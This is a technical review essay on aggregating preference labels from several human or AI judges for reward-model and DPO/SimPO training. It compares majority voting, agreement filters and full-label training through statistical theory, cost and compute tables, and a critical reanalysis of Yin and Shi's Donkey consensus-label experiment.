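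The choice of target mattered more than the choice of aggregator. The GAM's R² rose to 0.695 when the target was the average of all 14 personas instead of one chosen at random. For single personas, it ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Much of the error in the main experiment therefore came from using one function to predict personas that disagree, and no aggregator can remove that error without information about which persona it is predicting.

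Learned aggregators handle judges' scoring biases well. When Sprejer and colleagues made judges too harsh, too generous or too likely to give middling scores, the plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the GAM, a learned aggregator, stayed fairly stable. Bad target scores were a bigger problem. R² stayed above 0.50 with random noise in 30% of the target scores, but fell below 0.40 when half of them came from raters who were systematically biased or avoided extreme scores.

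An aggregator outputs a score for each answer. For training, the developer can mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen and use the difference in scores as a margin, but these scores no longer show how the ten judges disagreed. The method does not assume equal or independent judges, but it needs target scores that represent the preferences the developer wants, and those cost extra. Sprejer and colleagues tested how well the aggregator predicted such scores but did not train a policy on its output.

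## What statistical theory predicts

The theoretical predictions depend on why judges disagree. If judges share one reward and err independently, a split verdict is still evidence about that reward, so a learner that discards split verdicts needs more labels to reach the same accuracy. If their tastes differ, training on split verdicts can bias the policy. Discarding them can remove the bias, but this often takes a very large number of labels.

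### Keeping every label or taking a majority vote

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022; revised October 2026) analyses *n* items, each labelled by *m* judges. Every item has a list of numerical features *x*, and all judges share one list of weights θ. In the simplest version, a judge gives the positive label with probability σ(θ·*x*). This is the Bradley–Terry model if each item is a pair of answers, *x* is the difference between their features, and the reward is a weighted sum of features. In that case, the direction of θ determines which answer ranks higher, and its length determines how far the probability is from 1/2 for a given pair.

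When *m* judges each label the same *n* examples, logistic regression can be fit to all *nm* labels or to the *n* majority votes. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/*m* with all the labels but only as 1/√*m* with majority votes. Going from 25 judges to 100 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter with all the labels and to about half with majority votes.

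Learning from majority votes is slower because the label omits the vote count. A large panel of *m* judges almost always votes for the better answer unless the pair is close to a tie, so a 90–10 vote and a 70–30 vote produce the same label. Only pairs within about 1/√*m* of a tie have an uncertain outcome, and they make up about 1/√*m* of the data. Majority votes also make the learner overconfident, because the estimated θ is too long by a factor that grows as √*m*. Cheng and colleagues prove that recovering the right length from majority votes requires knowing the number of judges and the form of their errors.

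The loss from majority voting depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the share of items whose label probability is within ε of one half shrinks as ε<sup>κ</sup>. The variance after majority voting among *m* judges then scales as *m*<sup>−(2−κ)/2</sup>. Normally distributed features give κ = 1 and the 1/√*m* rate. When near-ties are common, κ is close to 0 and majority voting loses almost nothing. If they are so rare that κ exceeds 2, adding judges makes the estimate worse, because the majority labels contain too little noise for logistic regression to have a stable solution. Preference data on open-ended prompts probably has many near-ties, given how often people reverse their own choices, so the loss there may be smaller than with normally distributed features.

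These results assume that the learner has the right model of the judges' errors. If a judge clicks at random on one pair in ten, they will get even obvious pairs wrong 5% of the time, which the logistic curve doesn't allow. With such a mismatch, the variance from using all labels includes one part that shrinks as 1/*m* and another, caused by the mismatch, that doesn't shrink with *m*. Majority voting keeps its 1/√*m* rate, so it does better on a large enough panel. A learner can recover the 1/*m* rate by estimating each judge's error curve from the data. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, using all the labels gave lower classification error than majority voting.

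*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares the same two options using upper bounds on the trained classifier's error. Separate labels give the learner more data than aggregated labels, but the data is noisier. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are better when judges are few or err often, and that aggregation is generally better when there are many judges. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that majority voting loses least on noisy problems, but the two papers model noise differently. Cheng and colleagues assume that errors concentrate on near-ties, while Wei and colleagues assume that a judge is equally likely to err on every item of a given class. Wei and colleagues also compare worst-case bounds, which don't necessarily predict typical results.

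Wei and colleagues' experiments don't show whether separate labels or majority votes work better for small panels. On a set of photographs with three human labels each, about 18% of them wrong, separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy and majority votes 89.52% with a standard loss. Across three losses, their significance test gives a p-value of 0.71, so the difference could easily be chance. On photographs with about 50 labels each and fewer errors, majority voting was clearly better. It also tended to do better on two small datasets with two classes, as preference labels have, though the result varied with the loss and the number of judges.

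### New pairs or repeated labels

These comparisons assume that each item already has several labels. Filtering by agreement requires paying for those labels, and the same money could buy one label each for more pairs.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how to spend a fixed budget of test-set labels to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. A developer can collect *m* labels per item and take the majority, or collect one label each for *m* times as many items. They prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the right classifier. They found the same for small budgets in a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings.

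When comparing two classifiers, tripling the number of labels helps more if the extra labels go to new items than if each item is labelled three times. If a judge is right with probability *q*, taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers' measured scores by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead divides the random error in that gap by √3, or about 1.73. For a judge who is right 73% of the time, the majority vote multiplies the gap by only 1.39.

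The theorem applies directly to a test set for comparing two reward models, but not to training a reward model. For training, *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares bounds on the number of labels a learner needs. If judges err at rate η and the target error is ε, then with one noisy label per item, the total number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²). Taking a majority vote on every item before training requires about the same total, or slightly more once logarithmic terms are included. In experiments that Dorner and Hardt cite, repeated labels helped some decision-tree learners when the labels were very noisy, but single labels on more items worked better when researchers fine-tuned language models on data with realistic noise.

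Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where unlabelled items are expensive. In preference training, an unlabelled item is a prompt with two generated answers. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, generating the answers costs 1 cent, a human label 50 cents and an AI label 0.1 cents. The exception is therefore irrelevant for human judges, but it normally applies to AI judges, because a second AI label costs a tenth as much as a new pair of answers.

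### What an agreed label is worth

The earlier formula for unanimous verdicts implies that a label on which *M* independent judges agree is a Bradley–Terry label whose reward gap is *M* times their average gap. If the judges share one reward, with a gap of Δ between the two answers, one judge picks the first answer with probability σ(Δ), and *M* judges who agree have picked it with probability σ(*M*Δ). At a gap of 1, that is 73% for one judge and 88% for two who agree. Running ordinary DPO on agreed labels without correcting for this has the same effect as dividing β by *M*, so the policy moves further from the reference model than the developer intended.

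Fisher information measures how precisely a label pins down the gap. With *N* labels that each carry information *I*, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(*NI*). A single Bradley–Terry label carries *s*(1 − *s*), and a label that *M* judges agree on carries *M*²σ(*M*Δ)(1 − σ(*M*Δ)). For two judges, let *a* = *s*² + (1 − *s*)² be the chance that they agree. Dividing by the information in a single label gives

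$$\text{per agreed pair: } \frac{2(1-a)}{a^2}, \qquad \text{per label bought: } \frac{1-a}{a}$$

The table below shows values calculated from these formulas, not experimental results. In the last two columns, 1 is the amount of information in one label from one judge.

| Reward gap | One judge is right | Two judges agree | Information per agreed pair | Information per label bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
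| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 3.35 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 2.14 | 0.65 |
| 1.66 | 84% | 73% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

When two answers are equally good, a pair of agreeing labels carries four times the information of a single label. Getting one such pair takes four labels on average, so keeping only agreed pairs yields the same information per label collected as using single labels. At a gap of 1 between the answers, an agreed pair still carries about twice the information of a single label, but keeping only agreed pairs yields just 0.65 times as much information per label collected. Above a gap of about 1.66, where a single judge is right 84% of the time, an agreed pair carries less information than a single label.

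The last result holds even though the agreed label is more likely to be correct, because that label is also more predictable. If two judges were almost certain to prefer the first answer, seeing them do so would give us little evidence about whether the gap is 3 or 4, but an occasional dissenting vote would help us tell.

The filter also discards information when it removes split pairs. When two judges with the same reward disagree, each was equally likely to have picked either answer, so their individual verdicts don't indicate which answer is better. But the disagreement suggests that the gap is small. At a gap of 1, about 35% of the information in two labels comes from whether they match. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from a related intuition and has judges compare near-ties because those pairs are the most informative. An agreement filter does roughly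 the reverse, removing half of the exact ties but only 9% of the pairs with a gap of 3.

Requiring unanimity becomes less efficient as panels grow. With three judges and a gap of 1, a unanimous pair carries 2.07 times the information of a single label, slightly less than with two judges. The yield per label falls to 0.28. A majority vote of the same three judges yields 0.62 per label because it uses every pair.

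These figures apply to a learner whose estimates are already close to the truth. Discarding split pairs does less harm early in training. When a policy starts with no preference between two answers, two conflicting labels produce equal and opposite updates, so training on both has the same immediate effect as skipping the pair. Once the policy prefers one of the answers, split pairs matter because they weaken that preference. Discarding them may therefore harm a short training run much less than the table implies, and it saves the compute they would have used.

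Total cost depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the second label. The next calculation uses a gap of 1 and the same prices as before, and adds 1 cent for training on each pair. In the last column, the developer combines both labels into a vote share for a single training example.

| | One judge, all pairs | Two judges, agreed pairs only | Two judges, both labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
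| Information per pair generated | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Cost per pair generated, AI judges (cents) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Information per cent, AI judges (one judge = 1) | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Cost per pair generated, human judges (cents) | 52 | 102 | 102 |
| Information per cent, human judges (one judge = 1) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.02 |

When AI judges are cheap and their errors are independent, keeping only the pairs on which two judges agree is about 50% more efficient than using a single judge. Keeping both labels for every pair is more efficient still, so most of the benefit comes from buying the second label rather than from discarding disagreements. With human judges, filtering is a third less efficient than using a single judge, and keeping both labels is about as efficient as using one.

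### When judges have different tastes

The predictions change if judges disagree because they want different things. Shirali and colleagues take the average of all users' rewards as the target for a single policy, because labels determine each user's reward only up to an added constant. If the combined ranking must not depend on those arbitrary constants, under mild conditions the combining rule has to be a weighted sum, and equal weights give the average. They accept that a policymaker might choose other weights, for example to favour disadvantaged groups.

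No method can reliably learn this average from anonymous labels. Suppose that 99% of users are indifferent between all answers and the remaining 1% have rewards 100 times as large as in some ordinary population. The average reward is the same as in the ordinary population, but the pooled labels never split more unevenly than 50.5 to 49.5. As the minority shrinks and its rewards grow in proportion, the labels approach fair coin tosses, whatever the average ranking is.

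DPO on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate. This is because, at the minimum of the DPO loss, the policy's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over the alternatives in the data, equals the actual win rate among users. Raising an answer's implied reward raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often must end up with higher implied rewards. A win rate only weakly reflects how strongly users feel, because a user who detests an answer can't vote against it more than once.

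In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, every user gives answer 1 a reward of 0.5. Answer 2 gets 1 from the 90% of users who slightly prefer it and −10 from the 10% who find it offensive. Answer 2 wins 56% of the pooled votes, so DPO ranks it first, although its average reward is 0.6 lower.

An agreement filter would get this example right, but it would need an absurd number of verdicts. A panel of ten that matches the population has nine users from the majority and one from the minority. Their gaps between answer 2 and answer 1 add up to −6, so a unanimous verdict is about 400 times as likely to favour answer 1 as answer 2. But the panel is unanimous on only about one pair in 6,400, so each usable label requires about 64,000 verdicts.

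It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Shirali and colleagues compared the Borda and average-reward rankings on opinion-survey questions and found that they matched in most, but not all, cases. They suggest that the groups, defined by political leaning, often gave very similar answers.

The corrected loss for unanimous pairs, described earlier, removes this bias given enough data. The guarantee (Proposition 6.1) requires that every pair has one label from each type of user, that the types are equally common, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. With more than three types, no such loss can use the split pairs (Theorem 6.2). This result applies to losses that depend on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

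Shirali and colleagues prove Theorem 6.2 by examining how strongly each pattern of votes pushes the policy. For the guarantee to hold, the pushes must balance exactly when the policy's reward difference equals the users' average difference, whatever the individual differences are. They consider cases where all but one or two users are certain of their votes, with some certain users on each side, so that only a few split patterns can occur. The pushes can balance in all of these cases only if every split pattern has a push of zero. Roughly, a split vote could come from mild or extreme preferences, and a policy that represents only the average difference doesn't capture which.

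The theorem concerns bias and does not show that filtering makes training more data-efficient. Shirali and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as a waste of data. Developers who know which judge gave each label can avoid this waste by using the approximate correction to DPO or by averaging separate reward models, both described earlier. Averaging can use the pairs on which judges disagree without introducing bias, because each reward model has to represent only one type of user.

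Shirali and colleagues first tested the unanimous-pairs loss in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible answers and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, while the new loss largely recovered the best policy. Because the dataset was large, the difference came from bias rather than a shortage of labels.

The Llama test described earlier also included training reward models, and every comparison was run five times. The percentages show how often the trained model ordered two test answers the same way as the average reward.

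| | One random user's label per pair | Unanimous labels, corrected loss | Gain in each of five runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 |
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 |

The gain was positive in all ten comparisons, but it doesn't show that agreement reduces the number of labels needed, because the simulation redrew votes until all three users agreed. The baseline used 160,800 labels, one per pair, and the unanimous dataset needed at least three times as many, or 482,400. The true number must be much higher because three indifferent users need 12 votes on average to reach agreement, and users with opposed tastes need more. The redrawing also kept every pair in the training set, whereas a real filter would drop the contested ones. A fairer comparison would give ordinary DPO the same number of votes, or use those votes to train personal reward models.

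### What the assumptions leave out

The calculations for judges with a shared reward depend heavily on the judges' errors being independent. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, the second label adds less information, and if their errors always coincide, a label they agree on is no more informative than a single judge's label. The assumption of random error is also doubtful for AI judges. A biased judge repeats its mistakes on the same pair and probably makes similar ones on similar pairs. With more data, the policy would then learn these mistakes, because they would not average out.

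Shirali and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the panel represents the users. Three AI judges are not a sample of three types of user, so any average reward recovered from their unanimous labels would be the judges' average rather than the users'. Judges on real panels may differ in taste, make random errors and share biases, and none of these theorems covers all three together.

Most of the results also describe simple learners with large amounts of data. Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed list of features and let the number of items go to infinity, and their rates apply to large panels of judges. A developer usually has two or three judges and fine-tunes a model with billions of parameters in one or a few passes over the data. Whether a wrong label does lasting damage in such a run depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and what the model already knows. Fisher information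 does not include these factors.

Finally, the theory is about how accurately a learner estimates the reward, while efficiency here means improvement in the policy. The two can differ most on near-ties, which carry the most information about the reward. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers barely lowers quality, so a filter that discards many near-ties could lose a good deal of information with very little effect on the policy's quality.

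## The controlled experiment on the Donkey dataset

Only a training experiment can show how much consensus labels improve the policy itself. Yin and Shi ran the most direct one, training the same policy separately on consensus labels and on each judge's own labels. They conclude that consensus labels are a significantly more data-efficient signal. Their results support this if efficiency means improvement per training pair, but consensus labels improved the policy much less per verdict. The experiment also lacks the controls needed to tell whether the second judge was necessary.

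### Prompts, judges and training

The Donkey dataset has 10,000 synthetic open-ended prompts, each with two GPT-4o answers. Because one strong model wrote both answers, they differ much less than the answers in most preference datasets. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, rated the answers 9.33 out of 10 on average, with a typical gap of only 1.20 between the two answers in a pair. The first and second answers also have the same average length, about 884 tokens.

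Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, judged every pair. Skywork-Reward comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and AI models curated preference data together. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 interpretable attributes, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The two judges agreed on the winner in about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. An agreement filter therefore keeps about 6,300 pairs and discards about 3,700.

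One discarded pair responds to a request to check construction plans for safety violations, but the prompt includes no plans. Both answers give general guidance on checking plans against US workplace-safety rules. Skywork-Reward gave the higher score to the answer with sample report entries, and ArmoRM gave it to the one with a longer checklist and a report outline, but neither choice is clearly a mistake.

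The policy was Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model that already follows instructions. Yin and Shi trained it with SimPO for six epochs, or passes over the data. That is unusually long. Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, tried one to three epochs and found that one generally worked best. With six epochs, each wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction six times, so removing doubtful labels may help more than in an ordinary run.

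Yin and Shi evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, using the length-controlled win rate for the latter. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and report that it agrees with human judgments 67.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator.

### Consensus labels against one judge's labels

The table shows the main results. The last column is the average of the two benchmarks.

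| Labels used for training | Pairs in training | Verdicts needed | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 6,300 | 20,000 | 52.21 | 59.5 | 55.86 |
| Skywork, all pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 48.20 | 64.6 | 56.40 |
| ArmoRM, all pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 49.29 | 60.0 | 54.65 |
| Skywork, subset | about 6,000 | about 6,000 | 47.15 | 57.1 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM, subset | about 6,000 | about 6,000 | 49.80 | 54.1 | 51.95 |
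| Consensus, plus random labels on split pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 51.23 | 58.0 | 54.62 |
| Consensus, reversed | 6,300 | 20,000 | 36.63 | 36.6 | 36.62 |

With about the same number of training pairs, training on consensus labels scored 3.7 points higher than training on Skywork's labels and 3.9 points higher than training on ArmoRM's. It also came within 0.5 points of training on all 10,000 pairs with Skywork's labels, and scored 1.2 points higher than training on all 10,000 with ArmoRM's.

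The direction of the labels matters. A policy trained with random labels on every pair averaged 46.36. Training on correct consensus labels instead raised the average by 9.5 points, and training on reversed ones lowered it by 9.7. Exposure to Donkey's prompts and answers therefore can't account for the result.

Training on 6,300 agreed pairs gave about the same score as training on 9,500 ordinary pairs would have, estimated from a straight line between Skywork's scores with 6,000 and 10,000 pairs. By this estimate, agreement reduced the number of pairs needed by about a third, and each agreed pair was equivalent to 1.5 ordinary pairs. The earlier information calculation gives about 1.9 for two independent judges who agree 63% of the time, so theory and experiment match at least in the direction of the effect.

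### What the second judge contributed

Yin and Shi attribute the advantage to removing one judge's idiosyncratic noise. But every consensus label is, by definition, also Skywork's label, so the consensus run and the smaller Skywork run used labels from the same judge on different pairs. The second judge only chose the pairs and did not correct any labels.

Yin and Shi do not say how they chose the 6,000 pairs for the single-judge runs. If they chose at random, as seems likely, each subset had about 3,800 agreed pairs and 2,200 split ones. The comparison then shows that agreed pairs are better training data than a random mixture, but there are at least two possible reasons. Agreement may remove wrong labels, or it may select pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A single judge might be enough to find those clearer pairs, by keeping the ones with the largest margins. The obvious control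 is a run on the 6,300 pairs where Skywork's own margin is largest, which would need only half as many verdicts. Without that run, the experiment can't show that a second judge was necessary.

Four of the runs in the table give a cleaner comparison because they share the same 6,300 consensus labels and differ only in how they treat the 3,700 split pairs. Compared with discarding those pairs, using Skywork's labels for them raised the average by 0.5 points, while ArmoRM's labels and random labels each lowered it by 1.2.

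Yin and Shi conclude that individual labels contain a signal, though a weaker one than consensus labels, because Skywork's labels did better than random ones. But ArmoRM's labels on the same pairs did about as well as random ones (54.65 against 54.62). The two judges give opposite labels on split pairs. If one answer in each pair were simply better and Skywork picked it more often than chance, ArmoRM would pick it less often than chance, and its labels should do worse than random ones.

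The results on the separate benchmarks fit that explanation even less well. Training with random labels on the split pairs scored higher than training with either judge's labels on AlpacaEval 2, but lower than with either on Arena-Hard. The two judges' labels on these pairs are opposite, so they can't both be more accurate than random labels, or both less accurate.

One possible explanation is that a policy learns a consistent habit from a single judge's labels, perhaps writing longer or shorter answers, and that this habit raises its score on one benchmark but not the other. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained on Skywork's labels wrote answers 34% longer than the original model's, while the policy trained on ArmoRM's labels wrote answers 10% shorter. The consensus policy's answers were 17% longer. A policy trained on random labels would not learn a consistent preference for long or short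 answers. Chance differences between training runs could also produce this pattern.

Habits can affect consensus labels too. Yin and Shi illustrate the effect of reversing the labels with two answers about wrapping a present. GPT-5.2 gave the consensus policy's answer 92 out of 100 and the reversed policy's answer 83, and the difference they point out is in layout and headings. One example proves little, but two reward models and an AI evaluator could easily share a preference for tidy formatting.

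There is also some evidence that a judge's agreement with another judge is a poor guide to how useful its labels are. Yin and Shi measured how often several other judges agreed with Skywork. Gemma3-4b-it, a small general language model, agreed least often, at 53.01%. Yet the policy trained on its labels appears to have scored 54.77 on AlpacaEval 2, the best result for any judge and 2.6 points above the consensus policy. The score might reflect preferences that Gemma3-4b-it shares with the evaluator, and without an Arena-Hard result it is hard to know whether its labels were better overall.

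### Verdicts and compute

The consensus run used 6,300 pairs, but finding them took 20,000 verdicts. The gains below are measured from 46.36, the score with random labels.

| | Consensus only | Skywork, all pairs | ArmoRM, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over random labels (points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Gain per 1,000 training pairs | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gain per 1,000 verdicts | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

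Consensus labels were less than half as efficient per verdict as Skywork's labels alone. The consensus run scored slightly lower on average, and its labels would have cost about twice as much with human judges.

The experiment also leaves out the fairest comparison for a fixed labelling budget, which is 20,000 pairs with one Skywork label each. Skywork's average rose by 4.3 points between 6,000 and 10,000 pairs and showed no sign of levelling off, so at 20,000 pairs it would probably have passed the consensus score. But that run would have needed another 20,000 GPT-4o answers, which may cost far more than the verdicts.

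Reward models take little compute to run, so filtering could still take less compute overall. As a rough estimate, running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training it on one takes about six. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and the policy about 2.6 billion, so judging a pair takes about as much compute as training on it for one epoch. The table gives compute in units of that amount, assuming that both judges are the same size.

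| | One judge, all pairs | Two judges, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Training for six epochs | 60,000 | 37,800 |
| Total with six epochs | 70,000 | 57,800 |
| Total with one epoch | 20,000 | 26,300 |

With six epochs, the filter reduces the compute used for judging and training by about 17%. With one epoch, it increases that compute by about 32%, because discarding a pair saves only one training step. The saving therefore depends on the long training run. A larger policy would favour the filter, since training would take more compute relative to judging. Both approaches also need the same 20,000 GPT-4o answers, so the percentage difference in total compute is smaller.

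A developer might gain more from finding one good judge than from adding a second. When Meng and colleagues replaced an older reward model, PairRM, with ArmoRM, their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy improved from 44.7 to 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2. They also changed some of SimPO's settings, so the new judge may not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain was larger than any difference between consensus and single-judge labels in the Donkey experiment.

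### Adding a third and fourth judge

Yin and Shi also tried stricter filters. Requiring two judges to agree left 6,300 pairs, and the model trained on them scored 52.21 on AlpacaEval 2. Requiring three left 4,000 pairs and the score was 50.79. Requiring four left 3,000 pairs and the score was 46.70.

They attribute the decline to a shortage of data, which is consistent with their results on smaller Skywork datasets. Policies trained on Skywork's labels scored 39.88 with 2,000 pairs and 47.15 with 6,000. Linear interpolation gives about 43.5 at 4,000 pairs and 41.7 at 3,000, so the policies trained on three-judge and four-judge consensus scored 7.3 and 5.0 points higher than policies trained on as many pairs with Skywork's labels probably would have. The pairs that survive a strict filter may well be good training data, but there are too few of them.

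These results don't show whether stricter agreement makes the remaining pairs better. Testing that would require training on 4,000 or 3,000 pairs drawn at random from the two-judge consensus set. If the results matched those from the stricter filters, requiring the third and fourth judges to agree would not have improved the pairs.

Stricter filters also need more verdicts. The third judge only has to compare pairs on which the first two agree, and the fourth only those on which the first three agree. Three-judge consensus therefore needs 26,300 verdicts instead of 30,000, and four-judge consensus needs 30,300 instead of 40,000. Four-judge consensus still took three times as many verdicts as labelling all 10,000 pairs with Skywork, and it scored 1.5 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

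### Benchmarks, evaluators and chance

The consensus labels and Skywork's full set of labels nearly tie on average, but the results on the two benchmarks conflict. Consensus leads by 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Skywork leads by 5.1 on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM's full set also beats consensus on Arena-Hard, by 0.5 points. A developer who cared mainly about difficult prompts would therefore have no reason to discard the split pairs.

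Skywork's lead on Arena-Hard may come partly from writing longer answers. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because it has no length penalty, and Skywork's policy wrote the longest answers on AlpacaEval 2. Length can't be the whole explanation, since ArmoRM's policy wrote the shortest answers on AlpacaEval 2 and still did as well as the consensus policy on Arena-Hard.

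The amount of data seems to matter too. Going from 6,000 to 10,000 pairs raised the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points with Skywork's labels and 5.9 with ArmoRM's. On AlpacaEval 2, the same increase raised the score by only 1.1 points with Skywork's labels and lowered it by 0.5 with ArmoRM's. A filter that discards a third of the data will look better on a benchmark where more data barely helps.

The ranking also depends on the evaluator. Yin and Shi repeated part of the AlpacaEval 2 test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the evaluator, which agrees with human judgments slightly more often than Qwen2-72B-Instruct (69.1% against 67.9%).

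| AlpacaEval 2 score | Qwen evaluator | Llama evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.69 | 39.35 |
| ArmoRM, all pairs | 49.29 | 50.95 |
| Skywork, all pairs | 48.20 | 52.80 |
| Consensus only | 52.21 | 51.41 |

With the Llama evaluator, the Skywork policy moves from last place among the trained policies to first, and the consensus policy's lead over the ArmoRM policy shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.5. All three trained policies still clearly beat the original model. The main evidence for consensus labels is their advantage at equal numbers of pairs. Only one evaluator tested that advantage, because the repeat test left out the single-judge policies trained on 6,000 pairs.

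The differences in scores could also be due to chance. Yin and Shi give one score per policy, with no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds. On the conference's reproducibility checklist, they answered yes to a question about descriptive statistics such as error bars and pointed to their results section, which has none.

Other experiments give some idea of the likely noise. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates between about 32% and 41%, and 95% intervals of about two points either way on Arena-Hard. Those figures reflect the limited number of test prompts. Training the same policy again with a different seed adds variation. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), three SimPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a spread of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the spread over five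 seeds was 0.6 points. Variation between training runs was larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a different kind of fine-tuning project, at about twice the sampling noise.

If the spread between runs is 0.6 to 1.4 points on each benchmark and the errors are independent, two equally good methods would differ by more than about 2.7 to 3.6 points on the two-benchmark average one time in 20. The consensus policy's leads of 3.7 and 3.9 points over the smaller single-judge runs are just above this range. These leads are not independent evidence, because a lucky seed in the one consensus run would inflate both. The differences of 0.5 and 1.2 points from the full single-judge runs are well within the noise.

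The Skywork baseline with 6,000 pairs also looks suspiciously low. Skywork's Arena-Hard score was 58.4 with 2,000 pairs (inferred from its average of 49.14), 57.1 with 6,000 and 64.6 with 10,000. It would be odd if tripling the data made the policy worse. A straight line between the smallest and largest runs would put the 6,000-pair score at about 61.5, which would reduce the consensus policy's lead on the two-benchmark average from 3.7 points to 1.5. Three noisy points are not enough to establish that the baseline was unlucky, but repeating that run a few times would take little compute and would show whether it was.

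### Results on other models

Yin and Shi repeated the consensus training on two larger models from another family, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared each trained model with the original and with a version trained on DPO-Mix, an existing collection of about 7,000 preference pairs.

| Policy and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 24.21 | 54.6 | – |
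| Qwen2.5-3B, DPO-Mix | 20.40 | 58.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, consensus | 27.04 | 58.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 36.06 | – | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO-Mix | 34.45 | – | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, consensus | 43.04 | – | 75.0 |

Neither replication has a single-judge baseline. Both compare consensus-labelled Donkey to another dataset with different prompts, answers and labels. They give good evidence that Donkey can improve policies other than Gemma, at least on AlpacaEval 2, but Skywork's labels alone might have done just as well. On Arena-Hard, the 3-billion-parameter policy did no better with consensus labels than with DPO-Mix. The 7-billion-parameter test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, instead of Arena-Hard, so it doesn't show whether consensus labels still do worse on difficult chat prompts.

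The analysis of how consensus training changes the policy also lacks a single-judge policy for comparison. Yin and Shi generated answers to 20 prompts and measured the logits, or raw scores, of the tokens that each policy chose. The mean was 36.39 after consensus training, 33.85 after DPO-Mix and 30.08 after UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-rated answers. They take the higher logits as a sign of sharper preferences, but a higher mean doesn't necessarily indicate a more confident policy, because adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their charts of training loss and accuracy don't include a single-judge policy either, so none of these measurements separates the effect of agreement from the effect of Donkey's prompts and answers.

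### Quality gaps and the loss of reasoning ability

Yin and Shi's second claim concerns the answers more than the judges. Preference training often makes a model better at chat but worse at tasks such as mathematics, a side effect researchers call the alignment tax. Yin and Shi argue that pairs with a large quality gap cause much of this loss, and that pairs of excellent answers with a small gap mostly avoid it. To test this, they trained Gemma-2-2B-it on several kinds of pair. Qwen2-72B-Instruct rated quality and gap from 0 to 10.

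| Training pairs | Quality | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 37.70 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback, open-ended prompts | 8.64 | 5.51 | 53.20 | 12.8 |
| UltraFeedback, verifiable prompts | 8.44 | 5.43 | 43.85 | 14.0 |
| Two answers from Llama-3.2-1B | 7.04 | 4.80 | 43.29 | 16.6 |
| One from GPT-4o, one from Llama-3.2-1B | – | 5.48 | 52.40 | 16.8 |
| Donkey | 9.33 | 1.20 | 52.20 | 21.4 |

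Two of the large-gap datasets slightly beat Donkey on AlpacaEval 2, so a large gap did not prevent good chat performance. The large-gap datasets differed from Donkey in mathematics, where they all lowered the score. In a separate run on UltraFeedback, the MATH-500 score fell even further, to 6.6.

However, the table does not test the gap in isolation. Donkey's scores in the table match those of the consensus run, so that row combines a different source of answers with consensus labelling and probably fewer pairs. The UltraFeedback rows, for example, use 10,000 pairs each, with different prompts and much shorter answers.

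Consensus labelling probably did not protect the mathematics score, because the policy trained on Skywork's labels alone also scored around 21.4. The answers themselves may matter more. Plain fine-tuning on randomly chosen Donkey answers, without preference labels, gave 25.4, the highest score that Yin and Shi mention for this policy. Imitating GPT-4o seems to have helped with mathematics, and preference training kept less of that benefit.

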